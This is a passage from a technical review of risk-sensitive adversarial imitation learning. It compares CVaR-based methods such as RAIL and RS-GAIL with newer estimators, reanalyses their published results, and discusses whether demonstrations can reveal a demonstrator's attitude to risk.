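In adversarial imitation, each discriminator step changes the trajectories' costs and can therefore reorder them, whereas a known cost function always gives a trajectory the same cost. Suppose that 10 of 100 trajectories contain one instance of hard braking, another 10 contain one swerve, and the rest contain neither. The discriminator outputs 0.70 for hard braking, 0.69 for swerving and 0.5 for everything else. At a tail fraction of 0.1, the tail consists of the braking trajectories. If the next discriminator step swaps the outputs for braking and swerving, the tail consists of the swerving trajectories instead, even though the policy hasn't changed.

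This reordering immediately shifts the extra weight in the discriminator step from one group to the other. The policy step changes gradually because its weights depend on the excess over VaR, which is tiny for both groups. If the policy learns to avoid one behaviour, the behaviour with the next highest cost replaces it in the tail. What the CVaR term penalises therefore keeps changing, even when its estimates are accurate.

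### Newer CVaR estimators

Research on CVaR with known rewards has continued since RS-GAIL. These methods work with returns, so their tail consists of the lowest ones.

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) identified a problem they call "blindness to success". In their maze task, a short path to the goal passes a zone where a guard may impose a large penalty, and a longer path avoids it. At times a standard CVaR policy gradient took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of these successes were among the worst 5 per cent, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most training steps, the worst episodes all had the same return of −32, because the agent neither reached the goal nor met the guard. None was below VaR, so every weight in the policy gradient was zero and learning stopped.

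CeSoR has two parts. The first is a schedule that gradually lowers the tail fraction from 1 to its target over the first 80 per cent of training. The second is a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more common in training and reweights the resulting episodes to correct for this. Neither was enough on its own in the maze, where the schedule led to the risky short path and the sampler did not remove the blindness to success. In a driving game with a tail fraction of 0.01, the full method reduced the CVaR cost by 28 per cent relative to the baselines. CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, such as how often the car ahead brakes hard.

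*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combined a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one so that all trajectories could contribute to training. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) found that this mixture settled on the risk-neutral policy in a lunar landing task where the two policies should land on opposite sides.

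Their own method keeps every trajectory but cuts any return above a cap down to the cap. In terms of cost, this raises every cost below $\nu$ to $\nu$, and

$$E[\max(C,\nu)]=\nu+E[(C-\nu)^+].$$

For a fixed $\nu$, the policy that minimises this also minimises the CVaR term. Mead and colleagues proved that the capped problem yields a CVaR-optimal policy if the cap equals the VaR of such a policy. Since that VaR is unknown, the cap follows a smoothed estimate of the current policy's VaR but never drops below a chosen minimum. A successful trajectory now counts as better than a failed one, so the algorithm can learn from it. The method also spreads the capped return over the steps, which makes it easier to tell which actions helped.

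On a version of the maze with a tail fraction of 0.05, all six training runs with Return Capping found the CVaR-optimal path. Two of six runs found it with a CVaR version of PPO, a common policy optimiser, and none did with the standard CVaR policy gradient. On a simpler maze, Return Capping needed about half as many environment steps as the PPO version. The results in both mazes were sensitive to the minimum cap, and setting it too high led the agent to take the risky short path.

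Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all tail fractions from 0 to $\alpha$. They maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha+\omega\,E_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta],$$

where $\omega$ is between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is drawn uniformly. The two terms are equal, so the objective is still CVaR, but they allow different gradient estimates. For the second term, a neural network predicts the quantiles of future return from each state. The algorithm can train this network on every step of every trajectory, including the successful ones.

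Luo and Delage updated the policy after only 20 trajectories, so a tail fraction of 0.1 left two in the tail. In their maze, the new method quickly converged to the safe path. Return Capping also earned high returns but didn't find the safe path in all ten runs. On a lunar landing task with a tail fraction of 0.2, only the quantile method came close to always landing on the safe side. No one has yet proven that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, but gradually reducing $\omega$ to zero gives the full method the same convergence properties as the standard CVaR policy gradient.

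### Would they work with a learned cost?

No adversarial imitation paper appears to have used CeSoR, Return Capping or quantile gradients. These methods are also somewhat less needed in adversarial imitation. The GAIL term in RAIL and RS-GAIL uses all trajectories, so neither method completely ignores successful ones. Exact ties are less likely too, because a discriminator rarely assigns the same total cost to different trajectories. But a discriminator that easily recognises the learner can output values near 1 for everything the learner does. All the learner's costs are then nearly zero and barely differ within the tail.

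CeSoR's schedule would be the easiest part to adopt because it doesn't depend on the reward. It would replace the abrupt switch from GAIL pre-training to the full objective with a gradual one. In RS-GAIL, the tail fraction should change for the learner and the demonstrator together, so that an exact copy stays optimal throughout. Greenberg and colleagues found that a risk-neutral warm start, which maximises average reward, favoured the short path in their maze. GAIL pre-training should instead favour the long path if the demonstrator takes it, because GAIL imitates the demonstrator.

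The sampler is harder to transfer. If the learner trains on icy roads more often than the demonstrator drove on them, the discriminator can tell the two apart by the ice alone, so the discriminator step would need the same correction for altered conditions as the policy step. The sampler might still work with a changing cost, because Greenberg and colleagues designed it for a tail that moves as the policy changes, and part of each batch still comes from the original conditions.

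Return Capping's per-step costs would be easy to recompute after each discriminator update. Choosing the cap would be harder, because the VaR of the optimal policy changes with the learned cost. Mead and colleagues set the minimum cap from known returns, such as that of a policy that does nothing, but a learned cost has no such fixed reference. Quantile gradients have a similar problem, because each discriminator update makes the predicted quantiles out of date. Small discriminator steps might keep the predictions current.

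All three methods improve how the learner collects or uses its own episodes, but reducing the error in RS-GAIL's estimate of the demonstrator's tail would require more demonstrations.

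## How much did tail costs fall in the published experiments?

In nearly every published comparison, learners trained with a CVaR term had lower tail costs than learners trained with GAIL. Although Santara and colleagues (RAIL) describe high-cost episodes as possible catastrophic failures, neither they nor Lacotte and colleagues (RS-GAIL) counted failures. Both groups report only summaries of the true cost, such as its VaR and CVaR.

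Different failure rates can produce the same CVaR. Suppose a full run by a walking robot costs −4,000 and an immediate fall costs 0. A CVaR of −2,000 at a tail fraction of 0.1 could mean that the robot falls immediately in 5 per cent of episodes, or halfway through in 10 per cent.

### RAIL on five simulated robots

Santara and colleagues compared RAIL with GAIL on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Reacher is an arm that moves to a target, and the others are robots that run or walk on one leg (Hopper) or two (HalfCheetah, Walker and Humanoid). The demonstrators were neural network policies that came with GAIL's code. Both methods used the same number of demonstrations and training iterations.

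After training, they ran each policy for 50 episodes and measured the tail at a tail fraction of 0.1. Cost is the negative of reward, so lower is better, and the four running and walking tasks have negative costs:

| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator's CVaR | GAIL's CVaR | RAIL's CVaR | "Gain in reliability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 18 | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 | 60.57% |
| Hopper | 25 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 | 89.00% |
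| HalfCheetah | 25 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 | 21.60% |
| Walker | 25 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 | 25.13% |
| Humanoid | 240 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 | 72.78% |

RAIL had a lower VaR and CVaR than GAIL on all five tasks. Its CVaR was lower than the demonstrator's on Hopper and Walker, almost equal on Humanoid, and higher on Reacher and HalfCheetah.

The last column is easy to misread. Santara and colleagues express each learner's CVaR as a percentage difference from the demonstrator's, then subtract GAIL's percentage from RAIL's. The demonstrator cancels out of the numerator, which leaves

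$$100\times\frac{\mathrm{CVaR}(\text{GAIL})-\mathrm{CVaR}(\text{RAIL})}{|\mathrm{CVaR}(\text{demonstrator})|}.$$

For Hopper this is $100\times(-1{,}348+3{,}728)/2{,}675\approx89$. It doesn't mean that RAIL prevented 89 per cent of failures.

The demonstrator's CVaR still affects the gain because it is in the denominator. On Walker, the demonstrator had a VaR of −5,403 but a CVaR of only −2,311, because a few of its episodes went badly. If its CVaR had been as good as its VaR, the gain would have been 11 per cent instead of 25 with the same two learners.

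Walker is also an exception to the paper's motivation, which is that GAIL's tails are worse than the demonstrator's, because GAIL's CVaR there was already better than the demonstrator's. Santara and colleagues report only the gains in their two-page conference abstract, so its readers cannot see this. They also state in the abstract that RAIL did not reduce GAIL's average performance. The evidence is a set of learning curves, without a table of final means.

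### Five episodes in each tail

With 50 episodes and a tail fraction of 0.1, each CVaR is the average cost of about the five worst episodes. Comparing it with VaR gives a rough idea of how far the costs of those episodes exceeded VaR.

On Hopper, the demonstrator's VaR was −3,755, and its five tail episodes cost about 1,080 more than that on average, or 5,400 more in total. A fall ends the episode, and even an immediate fall would account for only about 3,755 of this total, so between two and five of the 50 episodes must have gone badly. RAIL's CVaR was within 18 of its VaR, so none of its 50 episodes went badly.

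RAIL's lead over this demonstrator could be luck. If both policies were equally prone to failure and only two of the 100 episodes went badly, both would be the demonstrator's about 25 per cent of the time. If five went badly, the chance that all five were the demonstrator's would be about 3 per cent.

The Walker result is even more fragile. RAIL's CVaR was 581 lower than GAIL's, or about 2,900 in total over five episodes. A full run earns about 5,400, so avoiding one early fall could account for the entire gain. About one fall could also explain why GAIL's tail looked better than the demonstrator's.

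The differences between RAIL and GAIL on Hopper and Humanoid are harder to attribute to the choice of episodes. VaR is the closest measure the paper gives to a failure rate. On Hopper, GAIL's VaR was −1,758, so at least a tenth of its episodes earned less than half as much as a full run, while RAIL's was −3,746. On Humanoid, GAIL's VaR was −2,641 and RAIL's was −9,252.

Santara and colleagues also plotted the costs of 250 episodes for GAIL and the demonstrator on these two tasks, and GAIL's costs had the heavier tails. They did not publish a similar plot for RAIL.

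Testing the trained policies on more episodes would not show how much the results depend on the training run. Santara and colleagues do not report confidence intervals or repeated training runs with different random seeds. They smoothed their learning curves over 21 iterations because the mean cost varied so much between iterations. A policy saved slightly earlier or later could therefore have scored quite differently.

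RAIL may also have had an advantage in tuning. Santara and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each task after a coarse search, while keeping GAIL's published settings. They don't report which score they used to choose $\lambda$.

### RS-GAIL's noisy tasks

Lacotte and colleagues added noise to four standard tasks to make them more random. In CartPole, the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They made one of the two pushes unreliable, so that with probability 0.2 its force is multiplied by a random whole number from 0 to 8. In Pendulum, the learner swings up a pendulum by applying torque, and with probability 0.2 the torque is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 4.

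For both tasks, the demonstrator was a policy trained to reduce CVaR. For Hopper and Walker, it was a policy trained on the original task to maximise average reward.

On Hopper and Walker, Lacotte and colleagues left the physics unchanged and added noise to the cost. They ran the demonstrator for 500 episodes and sorted the state-action pairs into 15 clusters. Any new pair belongs to the cluster of the nearest pair in this dataset. If that cluster contains a share $w$ of the demonstrator's pairs, the noisy cost on Hopper is

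$$c_{\text{noisy}}(s,a)=\frac{|Z|}{0.2+\sqrt w}\,c(s,a),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable cut off at ±10. Walker has a similar formula. The factor is larger and more variable in regions that the demonstrator rarely visits, which is meant to make those regions risky.

But the costs in these tasks are mostly negative, so a larger factor also means a larger reward. For a step with an original cost of −3, the noisy cost averages −3.4 (standard deviation 2.6) in a cluster with a quarter of the demonstrator's pairs, and −8.0 (standard deviation 6.0) in a cluster with 1 per cent of them. Costs in the rarer cluster vary more, but the average reward is more than twice as large. Over a long episode, a policy that spends more time there could have both a lower mean cost and a lower CVaR.

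The noise also couldn't have influenced training, because none of the three methods trains on the true cost and the demonstrators on Hopper and Walker came from the original tasks. The noise changed only the final scores, so during training these two tasks were as deterministic as in the RAIL experiments.

If $Z$ is redrawn at every step, most of the noise cancels out even in the scores. The demonstrator's mean cost on Hopper was −6,096. For full runs of 1,000 similar steps with that mean, noise alone would put the average of the worst 30 per cent of runs about 170 above the mean. The demonstrator's actual CVaR was 506 above it, so most of this tail probably comes from variation in how the robot moved, including falls.

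### Results over ten training runs

Lacotte and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds, 100 demonstrations and 100 new trajectories per iteration. GAIL took three policy steps per iteration and the other methods took one, based on a separate grid search for each method. After training, they ran another 100 iterations and tested each of the 100 resulting policies for 300 episodes. With their tail fraction of 0.3, each policy's tail contains 90 episodes, compared with about five in the RAIL experiments.

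These are the averages over all 100 policies and ten seeds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. RS-GAIL here means the Jensen-Shannon version:

| Task | Measure | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Mean | −333 | −296 ± 12 | −315 ± 3 | −319 ± 3 |
| CartPole | CVaR | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | Mean | 162 | 907 ± 41 | 1,150 ± 81 | 908 ± 89 |
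| Pendulum | CVaR | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | Mean | −6,096 | −5,428 ± 191 | −5,638 ± 220 | −5,622 ± 198 |
| Hopper | CVaR | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | Mean | −7,651 | −6,542 ± 252 | −6,894 ± 241 | −6,921 ± 230 |
| Walker | CVaR | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

CartPole gives the clearest support for RS-GAIL. In the standard task, the learner earns one point for each step that the pole stays up. On that scale, the CVaR, which is the average over the worst 30 per cent of episodes, was 109 steps for GAIL, 163 for RAIL and 208 for RS-GAIL, compared with 294 for the demonstrator. GAIL's CVaR was 63 per cent below the demonstrator's, although its mean score was within 11 per cent. RAIL closed 29 per cent of the CVaR gap between GAIL and the demonstrator, and RS-GAIL closed about half.

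Lacotte and colleagues write that RS-GAIL's advantage becomes statistically significant when they average only the best policies. On CartPole, its CVaR interval does not overlap the other two even without that restriction. It still does not overlap them if the intervals are widened by about 15 per cent, which would be more appropriate for only ten seeds.

On Pendulum, every method did far worse than the demonstrator. RS-GAIL had a slightly lower CVaR than GAIL, but their intervals overlap. RAIL was worse than GAIL on both mean and CVaR. The paper lists RAIL's combined score (the mean plus $\lambda$ times CVaR) as 1,973, which appears to be a misprint because the printed mean and CVaR give about 1,914.

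On Hopper and Walker, the results don't distinguish RAIL from RS-GAIL. Both had better tails than GAIL on Walker, but on Hopper all three intervals overlap. GAIL's whole cost distribution was worse than the demonstrator's by roughly the same amount, so its tail was not unusually poor on these tasks. It fell short by 668 in the mean and 677 in CVaR on Hopper, and by 1,109 and 1,099 on Walker.

Some of the tail improvement reflected better performance overall. On Hopper, RS-GAIL's CVaR was 289 lower than GAIL's, and its mean cost was 194 lower. The tail improved more relative to the mean on Walker, where CVaR was 770 lower and mean cost was 379 lower.

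In Hopper, RAIL's combined score is slightly better than RS-GAIL's, at −5,895 ± 231 against −5,882 ± 209. This contradicts the paper's statement that RS-GAIL was best on the risk-sensitive measures, although the difference is much smaller than the intervals. The score also reflects little of the tail, because CVaR contributes only about 4 per cent of it with $\lambda=0.05$.

Lacotte and colleagues tested the Wasserstein version, W-RS-GAIL, only on CartPole. The worst 30 per cent of episodes lasted an average of 30 ± 14 steps with Wasserstein GAIL and 59 ± 27 with W-RS-GAIL. The tail term may have helped, but both methods did worse than ordinary GAIL, which averaged 109 steps.

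### Selecting the ten best policies

Lacotte and colleagues also report averages over only the ten best of the last 100 policies from each training run. These CVaRs make a stronger case for RS-GAIL:

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −258 ± 8 | −229 ± 32 | −278 ± 8 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,411 ± 26 | 1,335 ± 81 | 1,175 ± 85 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −5,361 ± 226 | −5,541 ± 96 | −5,595 ± 83 |
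| Walker | −6,440 | −5,590 ± 335 | −6,172 ± 136 | −6,451 ± 129 |

RS-GAIL now has the best CVaR on every task and reaches the demonstrator's level on Hopper and Walker. The Wasserstein version also improves, with a CVaR of −149 ± 31 on CartPole, compared with −60 ± 17 for its GAIL counterpart.

But choosing these policies requires the true cost, and anyone who had it could train on it directly. Lacotte and colleagues also chose the ten policies separately for each measure, so the policies with the best mean may not be the ones with the best CVaR.

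The procedure, as described, seems to use the same episodes to choose the policies and to score them, which would make the scores too optimistic. For example, if 100 identical policies had estimated CVaRs that differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10, the ten with the best estimates would appear about 17 better on average than they really are.

Selecting the best iterations helps most when a method's training is erratic. On CartPole, it improves GAIL's CVaR from −109 to −258, which puts GAIL ahead of RAIL and shrinks RS-GAIL's lead over GAIL from 99 steps to 20. GAIL's last 100 iterations evidently included policies with good tails, but training did not settle on them. Much of RS-GAIL's benefit on this task may therefore come from steadier training. Steadier training is still useful, because a user without the true cost cannot tell which iterations to keep. For the same reason,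 the averages over all 100 policies better indicate what a user would get.

RAIL keeps its small lead in Hopper's combined score, at −6,340 against −6,325 for RS-GAIL. But both scores are better than the selection procedure allows. The ten policies with the best combined score can't do better than the best mean plus $\lambda$ times the best CVaR, which is −6,326 for RAIL and −6,312 for RS-GAIL. The reported scores are lower than these limits by 14 and 13, about as much as RAIL's lead of 15.

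### Did GAIL have poor tails to begin with?

Lacotte and colleagues dispute the finding that motivated RAIL, that GAIL performs poorly in the tail. They did not see such poor performance with what they believed to be the same GAIL code. They say this is unsurprising because the policy is the only source of randomness in the original MuJoCo tasks. They give no results for these tasks, so readers cannot compare their tail costs directly with those in the RAIL paper.

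The code page for RAIL, by Santara and Naik, includes instructions to install the original GAIL code and copy its demonstrator policies, which supports the belief about shared code. The page contains no response to the criticism, and no published reply or replication appears to exist.

Determinism doesn't explain the disagreement. The standard versions of these tasks vary the starting position slightly, and Reacher also moves the target between episodes. More importantly, a policy that samples its actions can fall occasionally even if the physics is deterministic. In the RAIL experiments, the demonstrators' own costs had heavy tails on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid.

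Differences between training runs are a more plausible explanation, at least for some tasks. On Walker, the interval of ±352 for GAIL's CVaR implies a standard deviation of about 570 between seeds. That is as large as the whole difference of 581 between GAIL and RAIL in the original experiment. A single policy would vary even more, because each seed's score is already an average over 100 policies. On Hopper, GAIL's standard deviation was about 370, which is too small to explain the original difference of 2,380 so easily. (The added noise changes the scale of the costs, so these comparisons are approximate.)

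The tail fraction may also matter. If the walking robot in the opening example falls immediately in 5 per cent of episodes, its CVaR is −2,000 at a tail fraction of 0.1 but −3,333 at 0.3, so the larger fraction used by Lacotte and colleagues would make the same falls look less serious. Lacotte and colleagues also used more demonstrations, which could have helped GAIL, and ran RAIL with a corrected gradient.

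The two groups partly agree. In Lacotte and colleagues' own results on CartPole with unreliable pushes, GAIL nearly matched the demonstrator's mean cost but missed its tail cost by a wide margin. It is still unsettled whether GAIL has the same problem on the original MuJoCo tasks.

### A later test of RAIL

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compares its method, PG-BROIL, with GAIL and RAIL. PG-BROIL trains a policy to do well across many reward functions that could explain the demonstrator's preferences, both on average and under the least favourable of them. CVaR here measures uncertainty about the reward function, not variation between episodes.

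In one task, a simulated robot collects trash and should stay out of grey areas at the edges. In the other, an arm should reach a target without entering a region whose value is uncertain. The arm's test included target positions that were absent from the demonstrations. The results are averages over 100 test episodes per seed, with standard deviations:

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey area | Arm: steps in uncertain region | Arm: steps at target |
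|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The robot trained with RAIL spent less time in the grey area than the one trained with GAIL, but it also collected half as much trash. For each piece collected, it spent 2.0 steps in the grey area, compared with 1.7 for GAIL. It may therefore have spent less time there only because it did less of its task. In the arm experiment, GAIL and RAIL had almost the same results.

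Time in a forbidden area is closer to a failure count than any measure in the original RAIL experiments, but the reported figures are averages and don't show how bad the worst episodes were. Javed and colleagues also gave RAIL only three demonstrations on the trash task, compared with at least 18 in the original experiments. PG-BROIL had more information, including rankings of good and bad demonstrations and a short list of features that might affect the reward. Its large lead is therefore weak evidence on whether penalising the tail of a learned cost works.

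Javed and colleagues did not test RS-GAIL, and no independent test of it appears to have been published. When Lazzati and Metelli criticised both methods in 2025, they compared their own algorithms mainly with standard imitation methods that have proven guarantees.

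## What do the methods assume about the demonstrator's attitude to risk?

RAIL assumes nothing about the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The designer fixes the tail fraction and the weight $\lambda$ before training, and the demonstrations don't change them. RS-GAIL assumes the demonstrator minimises mean cost while keeping CVaR below a limit, and it uses the demonstrator's own CVaR as that limit. But Lacotte and colleagues don't infer the attitude from the demonstrations, which supply only the benchmark the learner has to meet. The designer still chooses the tail fraction, and $\lambda$ comes from a grid.

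Later papers blur this difference. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, describe RS-GAIL as assuming a risk-averse demonstrator, and Javed and colleagues put RAIL in the same group. RAIL doesn't belong there, since Santara and colleagues set out to lower tail risk whatever the demonstrator prefers. RS-GAIL doesn't strictly need a risk-averse demonstrator, because a perfect copy of any demonstrator has the lowest possible loss, but whether that copy is worth having depends on the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

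### Four drivers on three routes

Suppose a driver can get to work in three ways:

| Route | Minutes | Mean | CVaR at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | always 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Short cut | 90 on one trip in ten, otherwise 20 | 27 | 43.3 |
| Ferry | 10 on three trips in ten, otherwise 45 | 34.5 | 45 |

Four drivers give demonstrations:

- The risk-neutral driver takes the short cut, which has the lowest mean.
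- The risk-averse driver minimises CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.05 and takes the main road.
- The risk-seeking driver cares only about the best 30 per cent of trips and takes the ferry.
- The careless driver wants the main road but misses the turn on one trip in ten, and then needs 90 minutes.

The discriminator gets one record per trip, with the route and what happened on it. Demonstrations are unlimited and there is no entropy term. RAIL has a tail fraction of 0.1 and $\lambda=0.5$, and recomputes CVaR for each discriminator, as intended. For comparison, the second column solves RS-GAIL's original constrained problem at a tail fraction of 0.3, for a learner that knows the minutes:

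| Driver | Learner that knows the minutes | GAIL and RS-GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Short cut | Short cut | Short cut |
| Risk-averse | Main road | Main road | Main road |
| Risk-seeking | Short cut | Ferry | Ferry |
| Careless | Short cut | Main road, misses the turn on 10% of trips | Main road, misses the turn on about 5% of trips |

With RAIL, the learner trained on the risk-neutral driver still takes the short cut, although the main road would eliminate the tail. The discriminator assigns the main road the highest cost because no demonstration contains it. In this example, RAIL can only change how often the learner does each thing the demonstrator already does.

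It does halve the careless driver's mistakes, because they are rare, as with the detour earlier. If the driver missed the turn on 60 per cent of trips, the same calculation would give a learner that misses it on about 64 per cent.

RS-GAIL copies all four drivers. This is a poor result for the risk-seeking driver by the standard of the constrained problem, since the short cut is better than the ferry on both mean and CVaR. The learner can't find this improvement because it isn't given the information that cost is measured in minutes, and it must account for cost functions that penalise the short cut.

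Another problem is that a CVaR limit copied from a demonstrator includes the demonstrator's mistakes. Missing the turn raises the careless driver's CVaR at 0.3 to 50 minutes, which loosens the limit. A learner with access to the travel times could then take the short cut, the kind of gamble the driver was trying to avoid.

The designer's tail fraction is wrong for the risk-averse driver, but this seems to cause no trouble because the learner can copy the driver perfectly. Suppose instead that there are two imperfect learners. One takes 30 minutes on 99 trips and 130 on the hundredth, and the other takes 32 minutes every time. If the learned cost equals the minutes, RS-GAIL with a tail fraction of 0.3 and $\lambda=0.5$ gives them scores of 47.7 and 48. Lower is better, so the first learner ranks slightly ahead. The driver would compare CVaRs at 0.05, which are 50 and 32, and strongly prefer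 the second.

RS-GAIL also allows a learner with memory whose outcomes vary less than the demonstrator's, as in the two-step task. If a risk-seeking demonstrator gambled for the good outcomes, such a learner gives up what the demonstrator wanted.

### Copying an attitude or improving on it

Whether these results are good depends on what the designer wants. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists three uses for a demonstrator's risk attitude: predicting how the demonstrator would behave in a new environment, imitating that behaviour, and judging how much the demonstrator would value some other behaviour. A car that has to predict whether the driver ahead will overtake needs to know that driver's actual attitude to risk, even if it is reckless. Copying the attitude also makes sense when the demonstrator bears the consequences and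 has thought about them, as with someone who prefers a risky commute.

Improving on the demonstrator is the better aim when the tail consists of mistakes, or when other people bear the harm. A surgical robot, for example, should make fewer slips than the surgeon it learned from. Brown and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the application. A car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road should slow down or change lanes, while a robot vacuum cleaner on an unfamiliar floor pattern needs much less caution.

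A demonstrator's mistake and a deliberate gamble can look the same in the data, as a rare episode that went badly. RS-GAIL keeps both, while RAIL tends to suppress both, along with harmless rare behaviour. Telling them apart takes information that neither method uses, such as the true cost or a label on each demonstration. As future work, Lacotte and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the learner could be a more risk-averse or more risk-seeking version of the demonstrator, but the designer would still have to know which to choose.

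### The demonstrators in the experiments

The experiments can't establish how well either method handles different attitudes to risk. Only the CartPole and Pendulum demonstrators had learned to reduce CVaR. All the other demonstrators in both papers were trained to maximize average reward, and none was risk-seeking or human.

The demonstrators on Hopper and Walker had no risk aversion for the imitator to match. They learned on the noise-free tasks, and Lacotte and colleagues then added noise to the costs. The tails in the demonstrators' scores therefore come from that noise and from variation in how the robots moved, not from a choice about risk. Even if the demonstrators had been risk-averse, their behaviour after training on the noise-free tasks would not have shown it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the environment is deterministic, a demonstrator who always prefers more reward to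 less acts the same way whatever their attitude to risk. The physics of these simulated robots is deterministic, and a random starting position changes little, since the best plan from each start is still the one with the highest return.

Human demonstrators differ from trained policies in other ways too. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) made the largest comparison of the two in adversarial imitation, in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices. For two of their tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, they had demonstrations from both a human operator and a trained policy.

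The best design depended on whether the demonstrations were human or synthetic. GAIL's usual cost, $\log D$, worked best with human demonstrations, while the cost from AIRL, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, did better with synthetic ones. Human demonstrations also called for smaller discriminators that received only states as input, and for stronger regularisation. Orsini and colleagues suggest some reasons for these differences. People pause to think, so the same state may precede both waiting and moving. They could also stop whenever they judged the task complete, whereas every learner episode ran for exactly 200 steps, so the learner may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly.

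They concluded that synthetic demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones. Two tasks are weak evidence for such a general claim, and they measured average return rather than outcomes in the tail. But the finding still raises doubts about RAIL and RS-GAIL, whose settings and rankings come entirely from synthetic demonstrators.

Newer evidence bears more directly on risk. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards. The participants knew all the probabilities and gave an action for each combination of state, step and amount already earned. For 10 of the 15, the choice depended on the amount earned.

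This is what one would expect from people whose caution varies with their wealth. Lazzati and Metelli's example is a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Someone who has already earned €1,000 may well gamble, while someone with nothing may take the €50. The sample is small, the participants described their choices instead of playing, and asking separately about each amount may have encouraged them to vary their answers. Still, a memoryless policy without past earnings as an input could not reproduce most of the participants' choices.

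### Two explanations for the same trips

In general, even a better method could not infer the demonstrator's attitude to risk from the same data, because a different cost function can explain the same behaviour.

A driver who always chooses the main road over the short cut may be minimising the CVaR of travel time at a tail fraction of 0.05. The driver could also be risk-neutral but hate being very late, so that a 90-minute trip feels as bad as 130 minutes. The short cut's mean cost is then $0.9\times20+0.1\times130=31$, which is worse than the main road's 30. Both explanations predict identical demonstrations, so recording more trips would not show which is correct.

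The explanations come apart when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks end and the short cut has a delay on only one trip in a hundred. The driver who minimises CVaR now compares 30 with

$$20+\frac{0.01\times70}{0.05}=34$$

and stays on the main road. The driver who hates being late compares 30 with a mean of $0.99\times20+0.01\times130=21.1$ and switches. A learner that had picked the wrong explanation would make the wrong choice from then on.

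The same ambiguity arises for any demonstrator who maximises the expected value of $U(G)$, where $G$ is the total reward of an episode and $U$ is a utility function that expresses the attitude to risk. We can define a second task in which the state also includes the reward earned so far, and the only reward is $U(G)$, given at the end of the episode. A risk-neutral agent in this second task behaves exactly like the original demonstrator. Demonstrations therefore can't show whether the curvature of $U$ comes from the demonstrator's attitude to risk or from the reward, unless the reward is known or restricted in advance.

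RS-GAIL's learned cost doesn't reveal the demonstrator's attitude to risk, because the discriminator's best output is the same everywhere once the learner matches the demonstrator. At that point the learned cost no longer shows which outcomes the demonstrator dislikes, let alone how much the demonstrator dislikes uncertainty about them.

### Recovering the attitude when the reward is known

Lazzati and Metelli therefore take the reward as given and look only for the utility function. Their demonstrator chooses

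$$\pi_E\in\arg\max_\pi\; E\Big[U\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing. A straight line makes the demonstrator risk-neutral. A concave $U$, which flattens out at high returns, makes the demonstrator risk-averse, and a convex one makes the demonstrator risk-seeking.

Even when the reward is known, behaviour in one environment is usually consistent with many utility functions. Suppose the demonstrator can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays €100 with probability $q$ and nothing otherwise, and that the utility function $U$ is scaled so that $U(0)=0$ and $U(100)=100$. The demonstrator takes the €50 if $U(50)$ is above $100q$. If the demonstrator takes the €50 at $q=0.5$, we learn only that $U(50)$ is at least 50, so the demonstrator could be almost risk-neutral or extremely cautious.

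Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can ruin each of the three uses they have in mind:

- Two utility functions can fit the same demonstrations and yet have no optimal policy in common once the transition probabilities or the rewards change.
- Even in the original environment, a policy that is nearly optimal under one of them can be far from optimal under the other.
- The two can assign very different values to the same policy.

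More environments narrow the range. If the same demonstrator gambles at $q=0.75$, then $U(50)$ lies between 50 and 75. A test at $q=0.625$ halves the interval again, and further tests keep narrowing it. The same approach works for other amounts. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that, in tasks with at least three states, two actions and two steps, the demonstrator's optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards determine $U$ uniquely. Nobody can collect that much data, so the theorem is best read as showing that varying the environments can remove the ambiguity.

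Their practical algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for one utility function that fits the demonstrations from all the available environments. It starts from a guess and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the best policy for the current $U$ in each environment, keeping track of the reward earned so far.
2. Compare the distribution of that policy's returns with the demonstrator's.
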